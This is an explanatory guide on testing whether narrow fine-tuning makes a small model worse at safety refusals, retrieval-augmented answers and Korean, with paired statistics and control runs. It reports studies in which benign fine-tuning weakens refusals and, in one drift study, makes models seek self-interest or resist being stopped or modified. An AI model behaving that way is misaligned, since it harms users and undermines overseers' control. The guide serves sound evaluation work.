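# Does fine-tuning a small model on narrow synthetic data make it worse elsewhere? How to check safety, retrieval and multilingual performance

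## What a regression after narrow fine-tuning is

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model a little further, on a small set of new examples, so that it does one job better. Suppose a company wants a customer-support assistant. It starts from an open model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that determine what the model writes), has a larger model write 2,000 support dialogues, and trains the small model on them. The assistant now handles returns and late parcels well. But the company also relied on abilities that the dialogues didn't cover. It needs to know whether the model still refuses when someone asks how to build a weapon, still answers from the warranty terms when they are supplied with a question, and still works in Korean, which some customers write but none of the dialogues contain.

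The parent model is the model before narrow fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model is the model after it. A regression is a drop from the parent to the fine-tuned model on something that nobody meant the training to change. For example, the model has regressed if it starts explaining how to build a weapon. If the company wanted shorter answers, getting them is not a regression, even if they lower the model's score on a writing test.

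### What the training does to the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the team wants. The training program computes how probable the model makes that answer, then nudges the weights in the direction that makes it more probable, and repeats this for batch after batch. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

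$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parent's weights and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. Each of the $m$ examples has standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. For the company, all 2,000 examples in the sum are support dialogues.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the parent's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, give the update as

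$$W_{\text{finetuned}} = W_{\text{pretrained}} + \gamma_r A B$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\gamma_r$ is a scaling factor. The team chooses the rank $r$, which sets the size of the addition. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, less than 1%. The point was originally cost. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method because retraining all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 for every new use was too expensive.

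Many teams also expect LoRA to protect the parent model's abilities, since it leaves less room for change. It often does, but not reliably enough to justify skipping the check. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on machine-written programming exercises, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully fine-tuned model then averaged 0.414 and a rank-64 LoRA model 0.509. After training on mathematics, though, a rank-256 LoRA model had lost nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports settings in which LoRA forgets more. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) traces much of LoRA's apparent advantage to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. At a lower rate, full fine-tuning could beat LoRA at both learning the new task and keeping the old ones.

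The dialogues are synthetic data, which means that a program or another model wrote them. Real support logs are often scarce, private or messy, and a large model can write thousands of clean examples in whatever format the team wants. Synthetic data is also common outside customer support. MetaMathQA, one of the datasets that Biderman and colleagues used, holds 395,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-3.5 helped produce by rewording existing maths problems. Machine-written examples for a single task tend to have similar lengths, tones and opening words, so a model trained on them can learn a style of answering along with the task.

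### Benchmarks, leaderboards and retrieval

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. ARC-Challenge, for instance, consists of multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, and the score is the share a model gets right. A leaderboard, such as Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, ranks many models by their benchmark scores. The company needs to run a suite, or set of benchmarks, on both the parent and the fine-tuned model and compare their scores, but it doesn't need to rank them against other models.

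Even that difference can hide forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another, because a user who needed the forgotten fact gets nothing from the new one. They therefore measure forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a round of training and wrongly after it. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) gives an example from training Qwen-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic maths data. The model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell by 6.5 points, from 46.2% to 39.7%, but it went from right to wrong on 9.1% of the questions and from wrong to right on about 2.6%.

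The warranty question involves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search step fetches passages related to the user's question, the system places them in the prompt, and a language model answers from them. The search step usually relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts end up close together. Teams fine-tune both kinds of model, and either can regress. An embedding model trained on support questions may get worse at finding anything else. A chat model trained on dialogues that contain no documents may begin to answer from memory even when the right passage is in the prompt.

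### Why an unrelated ability can suffer

The model uses the same weights for every task, including handling Korean and refusing requests. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the standard explanation that an update that fits new data can overwrite weights an earlier task needs.

A toy model by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, makes the spillover easy to see. Their small network stores facts as pairs of a key (what the question is about) and a value (the answer). Every key is a blend of a component common to all facts, whose strength they label $\alpha$, and a component of its own. When the network trains only on new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact moves, to a first approximation, as

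$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. All of them get the same push, toward the region where the new answers lie, and the push is stronger the more the questions have in common. With $\alpha$ at zero this common push vanishes, leaving only slow damage to individual facts.

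The objective above rewards only support answers, so training also does nothing to prevent a change that improves those answers but ruins the model's Korean. A team could mix in some of the parent's original training text (called replay), but *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that this text is partly or wholly proprietary for most modern models.

Small models may also run short of storage capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or roughly 0.75 to 1.5 gigabytes for 3 billion parameters. Training uses computing power most efficiently at 7 to 20 tokens of text per parameter, but developers who want a small model to be as good as possible train it for much longer, in some cases on as many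 as 60,000 tokens per parameter. On this account, such a model is nearly full, so whatever it learns in fine-tuning has to displace something it learned earlier.

To test the idea, Marek and colleagues trained two models of 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish with no loss in English, while the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

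It is uncertain how far this carries over to a model 500 times larger. Limited capacity probably isn't the company's main worry either. Two thousand dialogues amount to perhaps a million tokens, mostly in patterns the parent already handles, so there is very little new to store. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, a penalty that held the old predictions in place also prevented far more forgetting than a larger model did, which suggests that the lack of a training signal to preserve those predictions matters more than a lack of capacity. Capacity should matter more when the new data contain much that the parent has never seen, such as a new language.

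### Lost, out of reach, or a changed habit

If the fine-tuned model fails a Korean question that the parent got right, it may have lost the knowledge from its weights. It may still have the knowledge but no longer recall it when given the usual prompt. Or it may still be able to recall the knowledge but have picked up a habit of answering that interferes. The benchmark score would be the same in all three cases.

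Controlled experiments have now established fairly well that a model can retain knowledge even when its score collapses. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on invented biographies and then on new biographies only. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts went on, and later declined for good. The old facts never reappeared in training, so they must have survived the collapse. The researchers then fine-tuned a real model, OLMo 2 1B, on new facts and subtracted the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the missing facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit didn't undo a slower erosion of individual facts, which looks like true loss.

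Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a different method in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then on text from which they had removed some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the removed rules, but their ability to interpret those rules in the input faded only after orders of magnitude more training. They saw a similar pattern in a model that had learned two languages and then trained on one. If real-world fine-tunes behave this way, a support model that has stopped writing Korean may well still be able to read it.

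*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals. The model answers the message "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Tang and colleagues class this as a forgotten ability. It seems at least as natural to call it a changed habit, in which the model has learned to answer everything with a number because its training data never required any other kind of answer.

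Refusals appear to work in much the same way. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 harmless fine-tunes of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Even in those that came to comply with most harmful requests, the internal states separated harmful requests from harmless ones as cleanly as before.

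The cause of a bad answer makes no difference to the customer who gets it, but it determines how the team should fix the model. A different prompt or a little extra training may fix a habit or restore access to knowledge the model still has, but erased knowledge has to be taught again. Below, "forgetting" means what it does in Harmon and colleagues' work, that an answer was right before fine-tuning and wrong after, whatever the cause.

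### From catastrophic forgetting to weakened refusals

The underlying problem is older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 described how a neural network that learned one set of items and then a second could abruptly lose the first. This became known as catastrophic forgetting, and researchers later found it in image classifiers and game-playing systems. For most of that time, they worried about the loss of skills and facts.

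In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that regression extends to safety. They fine-tuned two chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Nobody had deliberately put anything harmful into the training data. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations, forgetting of the safety training and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, without deciding between them. Their data covered many kinds of request, so the result doesn't show what 2,000 examples of a single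 task would do.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting when instruction-tuned models were trained further on small amounts of reasoning data. Of the 138 fine-tunes that Cao and colleagues examined, 54 raised compliance with harmful requests by less than 10 percentage points, while the most compliant model complied with 91.7% of such requests. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on an easy science test fell from 68.9% to between 50% and 61%, depending on the training set, after it was fine-tuned on narrow spatial questions. Tang and colleagues report an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities, though most of their models had specialised training in mathematics or programming, which is very different from training on a few thousand support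 dialogues.

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) is the closest match to the company's case. It reports the results of fine-tuning a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A guard, meaning a model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe, flagged 5.2% of the parent model's Korean answers to harmful prompts and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's. The study detected no change in that rate in English. A team that tested only in English would therefore have missed the problem, and would have had no reason to expect it from the model's size or the harmless training data.

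## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

A rise in flagged Korean answers, like the one Nikkumbh and colleagues found, points to the fine-tuning only if nothing else changed between the two measurements. Without anyone noticing, the server may round numbers differently, a software default may alter the prompt, or the training run may have gone badly by chance. The procedure below holds these factors constant where possible and measures the effect of the rest.

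### Write down what would count as a regression

Before running anything, the team writes down which benchmarks it will use, which comparison on each will determine whether the model got worse, and the largest drop it will accept (the margin). Once the results are in, the team can too easily find a reason to dismiss a 4-point drop in Korean, or search through thirty sub-scores until one looks bad.

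Kaplan (2026) gives a good example in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, which tested whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and Kaplan chose 0.3 points in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest. The analysis script also contained a prediction for every technique before any answers existed. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 passed because the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lay within 0.3 points of zero. Two of the predictions were too small by about a factor of two, which readers can check because the script recorded them beforehand.

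The margin should depend on how large a drop is acceptable for the product. A company might accept a 2-point drop in general knowledge if its assistant only answers questions about parcels, but only a much smaller drop in how well it handles harmful requests. The plan should also specify what happens if the model fails any part of the comparison, for example that the company will retrain it before release. A small margin requires many test questions, as the next section explains.

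### Fix the settings and run the parent again

The team has to test the exact version of the parent model that it fine-tuned, not a later release under the same name. It also has to run both models with the same system prompt (the standing instructions), chat template (the markup that separates the user's message from the answer), decoding settings (the rules for picking each token), answer length limit, numerical precision and hardware.

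The parent model's published leaderboard score probably comes from different settings, so copying it to save a run could make the comparison unfair. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 evaluations. They accept a new implementation if its results fall within 5% of the reference results. Larger deviations are fairly common, because authors often don't publish details such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. A 5% tolerance is reasonable for checking code, but many regressions are smaller than that.

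Rerunning the parent also exposes mistakes that produce plausible numbers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. When they later regenerated a baseline, the model left out the requested answer line on 1.1% of questions, compared with 24% before. The chat template had switched reasoning off by default, so the model had run in the wrong mode for four hours on four GPUs. Nothing had crashed, and the researchers noticed the mistake only because they already knew what the number should be.

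The template can affect the results even when it is used correctly. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares models before and after training on another model's outputs, with and without the standard chat template. All three model families became less safe in both conditions, but the size of the loss depended on the template. A team should run its comparison with the template and system prompt its product uses, so that it measures the loss its customers will see.

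Limits on answer length need to account for language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Greek as in English, so the same token limit cuts a Greek answer off much sooner. Korean could have a similar problem, depending on how the model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. It is safest to set a generous limit and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

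The scoring script can also bias the comparison, especially if fine-tuning changes how long the answers are. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first used a scorer that took the last option mentioned anywhere in a multiple-choice answer, so a model lost the point if it gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong. On one test, this favoured the fine-tuned model, which gave shorter answers, by 29.8 points. They fixed it by reading the requested answer line first and reporting how often that line was missing. Fine-tuning on support dialogues will probably shorten a model's answers too, so the same error could easily hide a regression.

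### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. Computers round the results of additions, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a server may add them in a different order when it processes more requests together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this changes the last digits of the probabilities, which can swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied. The rest of the answer may then differ too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs from the same model on the same hardware just by switching between BF16 and FP16, two common 16-bit number formats.

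Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions, then repeated the same command. Between the two runs, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With different serving software, a single GPU or an older type of GPU, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. Most of these changes cancelled out, so overall accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points, although accuracy on one benchmark moved by 0.53 points.

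Small errors have more chances to spread in long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of accuracy reached 9% in BF16 and was almost zero in 32-bit precision. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 percentage points of accuracy.

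The team should run both models in one session, on one machine, with the same batch size. Evaluating in 32-bit precision removes most of this noise, but if the product will run in 16 bits, the team should still test in 16 bits and treat the flips as noise. The test temperature should also match the product's. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama models complied with more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while Mistral 7B models showed no clear difference.

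### Test the checkpoint that would ship

Training usually saves several checkpoints, or copies of the model at different stages. The team should choose one by its performance on support dialogues kept out of training, and only then run the suite on that checkpoint. If the team picks whichever checkpoint does best on the suite, part of that score is luck.

Testing an early checkpoint and shipping a later one is no better. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, compliance with harmful requests rose or stayed high as training increased from one pass through the data to five.

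Teams should also test the model in the form customers will use, with any LoRA matrices merged into the weights and any compression applied. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct lost 1.7 points, so a team that compresses only the fine-tuned model would be measuring the effects of compression and fine-tuning together.

### Controls

Running the parent model twice and comparing the results shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. If its Korean score moves by 3 points between runs, a 3-point drop after fine-tuning is weak evidence of a real change. Comparisons where no change is expected can also reveal bugs. Kaplan's optimisation study included a technique that provably leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, but it appeared to change quality during development, which led Kaplan to two software defects. The fine-tuned model needs a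 second run as well, because Fraser and colleagues generally saw more variation between repeated tests of fine-tuned models than of their parents.

Training with several seeds shows how much the results depend on chance during training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions. Their models had 20 to 36 billion parameters, with about 4 billion active for each token, so the gap may differ in an ordinary small model. But the seed can also matter in small models. In one of Fraser and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter setups, the share of harmful requests fulfilled was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

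If the checkpoint that would ship has lost 7.7 points, customers get the worse model even if an unlucky seed caused the loss. Results from the other seeds help the team decide whether the dialogues caused it and whether next month's retraining will probably have the same result.

Another control is to fine-tune the parent on unrelated data of equal size, with the same settings. If this model loses as much Korean ability as the support model, the cause is probably something the two runs share, such as a high learning rate. Fraser and colleagues ran a related control by training a model on its own answers to the same questions. It was much less harmful than models trained on the original answers, which suggests that the content or format of those answers caused most of the harm.

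Finally, the team needs a model known to be damaged to show that the suite can detect a loss. Without one, finding no loss might only mean that the questions are too easy. Heavy compression is a simple way to damage general ability. In Kaplan's optimisation study, compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 3-bit weights lowered its rating by 0.5 points on English prose and 0.9 on Chinese. A test of refusals needs a model with weakened refusals, which the team should keep off any public server.

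### The disposition-drift study as a worked model

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, combines most of these controls in a test of fine-tuned models. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. The October study has three sets of questions:

- 30 on self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require
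- 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified
- 35 harmful requests

Each question in the first two sets comes in six wordings, and another language model labels the answers. Answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, so the confidence intervals are calculated with the 30 questions, rather than the 180 prompts, as the independent units.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The model trained only on correct answers was the control, and the model trained only on harmful answers was the known-bad model. Every model answered every prompt twice. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 cases, as expected by chance.

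The known-bad models did clearly worse than the control. On self-interest, Llama gave the desired answer 31 percentage points less often. Qwen, which can reason before it answers, fell by 12 points with reasoning on and 43 with it off. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen fell by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 with it off. A team that tests such a model only with reasoning on could therefore miss nearly all of the change that appears with reasoning off.

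Training the control on correct medical advice alone also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen without reasoning, compared with their parent models. These results are exploratory and come from only 35 questions, but they show why the decision to ship has to be based on a comparison with the parent. Comparing two fine-tuned models isolates the effect of the harmful answers but hides any loss common to both.

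Where Kaplan found no change, the study reports how large a change it could have missed. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drop was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and 8 to 11 points in Llama. On harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. That is too coarse for most safety decisions, so a company should copy the design but use many more harmful requests.

A before-and-after comparison should also have its margins fixed before any measurements are taken. Kaplan chose the main comparison for each experiment beforehand and planned with a 5-point margin in mind, but did not formally fix the margins before measuring. The optimisation study is a better model for this step because it set its 0.3-point margin in advance.

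### Choose the suite

The suite needs separate tests and a separate verdict for each ability at risk. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's drift study, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest alone fell by about 18. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, software for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. SafeTune similarly reports refusals of harmless requests separately from its average refusal rate over seven safety benchmarks. Without that separate figure, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

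Each part needs enough items and a parent score that leaves room to fall. A four-option test on which the parent gets 27% is nearly useless, because guessing gets 25%. Scores near the top vary little from run to run, which makes small drops easier to detect, but the questions may be so easy that a damaged model still answers them correctly. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) lists MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as saturated above 91%. That describes the strongest models, and MMLU may still suit a parent with 3 billion parameters, depending on its own score.

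Overlap between the test and the training data can hide a regression, because the fine-tuned model has already trained on some of the questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that 175 of the 450 items on their logic test shared 13 consecutive tokens with the training data. Removing those items changed some models' scores by 0.7 points and others' by as much as 22.2. With synthetic data, the search for overlap should include the generator's prompts and any examples in them, since someone may have pasted in benchmark questions.

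Such a search won't detect a style shared by the training data and the test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one family of commercial models both to write training data and to translate a maths test into Greek. The parent model scored 4.9 points lower on the machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, while the fine-tuned models scored slightly higher on the machine-translated ones, apparently because they had adapted to the translator's Greek. With the machine-translated questions included, one fine-tuned model seemed to beat the parent by 0.6 points, but the parent led by 1.1 points on the human-translated questions alone. If the company uses the same model to generate its training data and translate its Korean tests, its comparison may also favour the fine-tuned model unfairly.

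Some items should be private, meaning they have never been online. RTEB, a retrieval benchmark from Hugging Face, combines open and private datasets, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025). But Abbas and colleagues note that outsiders have no standard way to use private test sets. A company can more easily write its own private test set, ideally from real customer questions with personal details removed.

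### Full benchmarks, short versions and leaderboards

A full benchmark is safer for the final test, and running it on a small model usually costs little. Shortened versions make more sense during development. Contributors to Abbas and colleagues' work often check their code on a random subset, limited to $100 or 10% to 20% of the data, but a subset adds noise and can miss rare cases.

Kübler and colleagues found a less wasteful way to shorten MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test with 12,032 questions. They ran the parent ten times with a little randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the questions that switched between right and wrong when they compressed the model. The ten extra runs are worthwhile only if the team will test many models. The method also seems risky for fine-tuning, which can change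 behaviour far more than compression does. On a safety test, it would drop every harmful request that the parent reliably refuses, which are the requests the team most needs to keep watching.

Submitting to a leaderboard is rarely a substitute for running the tests. The team needs to see how the parent and the fine-tuned model each answer every question under the team's own settings, and a leaderboard mostly shows averages. Public tools can handle most of the testing. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that compares two models question by question. It builds on LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks.

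According to burtenshaw's announcement on Hugging Face, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best-known general leaderboard, retired in March 2025. Its benchmarks remain usable. Since February 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), individual benchmark datasets have been able to host their own leaderboards, to which anyone can submit results.

For embedding models, MTEB is still active. Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers (2026) released *mteb 2.27.22*, a new version of its software, on November 23, 2026, and Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard* describes a rebuilt leaderboard with finer filters. A team that wants to publish its embedding model can reasonably submit it there. For safety, RAG answers and multilingual chat, a team should check the date of a leaderboard's newest entries before treating its rankings as current. A team can still use the benchmark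 behind an inactive leaderboard, since a before-and-after comparison needs only the questions and the scoring rule.

### A plan for the support model

The company's plan might look like this. The item counts and margins are illustrative starting values, which the team should check with the calculations in the next section.

| Part | Items | Largest acceptable change |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English | 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, one fixed random sample | 2-point drop |
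| Following instructions, English | 541 IFEval prompts | 4-point drop |
| Harmful requests, English | 700 from SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, without duplicates | 3-point rise in flagged rate |
| Harmless requests, English | 500 alarming-sounding ones from OR-Bench | 4-point rise in refusals |
| Warranty answers, English | 400 private questions with passages | 4-point drop |
| General knowledge, Korean | 1,000 questions written in Korean | 3-point drop |
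| Harmful requests, Korean | The same 700, with translations checked by a Korean speaker | 3-point rise in flagged rate |
| Warranty answers, Korean | The same 400, translated and checked | 4-point drop |

Before testing the support model, the team runs the suite twice on the parent, and also on two known-bad versions of it, one compressed to 3 bits and one fine-tuned on bad medical advice like Kaplan's. It also runs the parent on the warranty questions with the wrong passages in the prompt. If the two parent runs differ by more than chance would explain, or part of the suite shows no loss in the model meant to fail it, the team can fix the suite without knowing which fixes would favour its own model.

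The comparison then includes two runs of the support model, which was chosen using held-out dialogues, and one run each of two copies trained with other seeds. The last model is a control trained on 2,000 machine-written recipes of similar length. The support model ships only if every part stays within its margin. If it fails, results from the other seeds and the recipe model can help explain why, but they don't change the decision.

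That makes nine full runs of 7,241 items, or about 65,000 answers. At 400 tokens per answer and 3,000 tokens per second, one GPU would generate them in about two and a half hours. A budget of ten GPU-hours leaves room for training, guard labels and mistakes, and costs $30 at an assumed $3 an hour. Having a larger model grade the warranty answers might add $30.

Labour, at $50 an hour, accounts for roughly $4,350 of the total cost of about $4,400. Writing 400 warranty questions at six minutes each takes 40 hours, checking 1,100 Korean translations at two minutes each takes about 37, and reading 200 answers whose verdict changed takes perhaps 10. Dropping the controls would save less than $60. Most of the labour goes into questions that the company can reuse for its next fine-tune.

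## How many test questions are needed and how to test the difference

The company's plan allows the flagged rate on harmful requests to rise by at most 3 points. Suppose the team starts with a smaller trial of 300 attack prompts, which are requests that a safe model should refuse. The guard flags 30 of the parent's answers (10%) and 42 of the fine-tuned model's (14%). But the 300 prompts are a sample of what people might send, and another 300 would have given different numbers. The team needs to know how far the measured 4-point rise could be from the true one.

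### Compare the answers prompt by prompt

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted the standard statistics of experiments to language model benchmarks, and most later work starts there. The simplest approach treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Their standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having only a sample, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{300} + \frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{300}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

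A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives −1.2 to +9.2 points. By this calculation, the rise could easily be due to chance.

However, both models answered the same prompts. Some attacks work on almost any model and others on almost none, which affects both models' scores in much the same way. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes most of that shared variation.

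| | Fine-tuned model safe | Fine-tuned model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent safe** | 250 | 20 |
| **Parent unsafe** | 8 | 22 |

On 272 prompts the two models got the same verdict. The other 28 are discordant pairs: 20 answers became unsafe and 8 became safe. To get the standard error, give each prompt a score $D_i$ of +1 if the answer became unsafe, −1 if it became safe and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. With $b$ answers that became unsafe, $c$ that became safe and $n$ prompts, the average score is the change in the flagged rate:

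$$\bar{D} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{20-8}{300} = 4.0 \text{ points}$$

Squaring $D_i$ gives 1 for every discordant pair and 0 otherwise, so the average of the squares is $(b+c)/n$. The variance is that average minus the square of the mean, and dividing by $n$ and taking the root gives the paired standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 1.75 \text{ points}$$

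The 95% interval is now about +0.6 to +7.4, which excludes zero, so the same 600 answers that looked inconclusive are now fairly good evidence of a regression. The gain from pairing can be larger. For typical compressed models, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If fine-tuning had made no overall difference, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would then be about 0.036, the exact two-sided p-value. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided test, which counts only splits in the harmful direction and gives about 0.018 here. A one-sided test is reasonable if the team decides on it beforehand.

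The team should report the change and its interval alongside the p-value, because the p-value doesn't measure how bad the regression is. If the team added 700 prompts that both models always refuse, the p-value would stay at 0.036, but the rise would shrink from 4.0 to 1.2 points.

The standard error formula is an approximation that works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against such approximations below a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, where no verdict changes on a private test of 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Yet if fine-tuning had turned 5% of all safe answers unsafe, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no change in those 50 prompts. Exact methods, such as the coin-toss calculation, are more reliable for small tests.

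### "No difference detected" is not "no regression"

Now suppose that 14 answers had become unsafe and 14 had become safe. The net change is zero, and McNemar's test shows no significant difference. But the standard error is still about 1.76 points, and the 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +2.9 points. This result doesn't show that fine-tuning did no harm, because the flagged rate could plausibly have risen by more than 2 points.

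A non-inferiority test deals with this by assuming at the start that the regression is at least as large as the margin. The model passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. At the usual 5% level, this means the upper end of the 90% interval must lie below the margin. The interval is 90% because the test uses only its upper end, and a 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end. With 14 flips each way, the model passes with a 3-point margin but not with a 2-point one.

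An equivalence test also checks the other end of the interval, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). It suits cases where a change in either direction would be a problem. For harmful requests, the company needs only the non-inferiority test, because it has no reason to reject a model for becoming safer.

Detecting a difference and meeting a margin are separate results, and a model can have either without the other:

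| Prompts | Became unsafe / became safe | Change | 90% interval | Difference detected at 5% | Meets 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 / 8 | +4.0 | +1.1 to +6.9 | Yes | No |
| 300 | 14 / 14 | 0.0 | −2.9 to +2.9 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 160 / 120 | +1.3 | +0.4 to +2.2 | Yes | Yes |

In the last case the model has almost certainly become slightly less safe, but by an amount the company had decided to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, reports real examples of small but detectable differences. McNemar tests found a difference between the two languages for four models, but each was at most 4.8 points, well inside a margin of 10 points.

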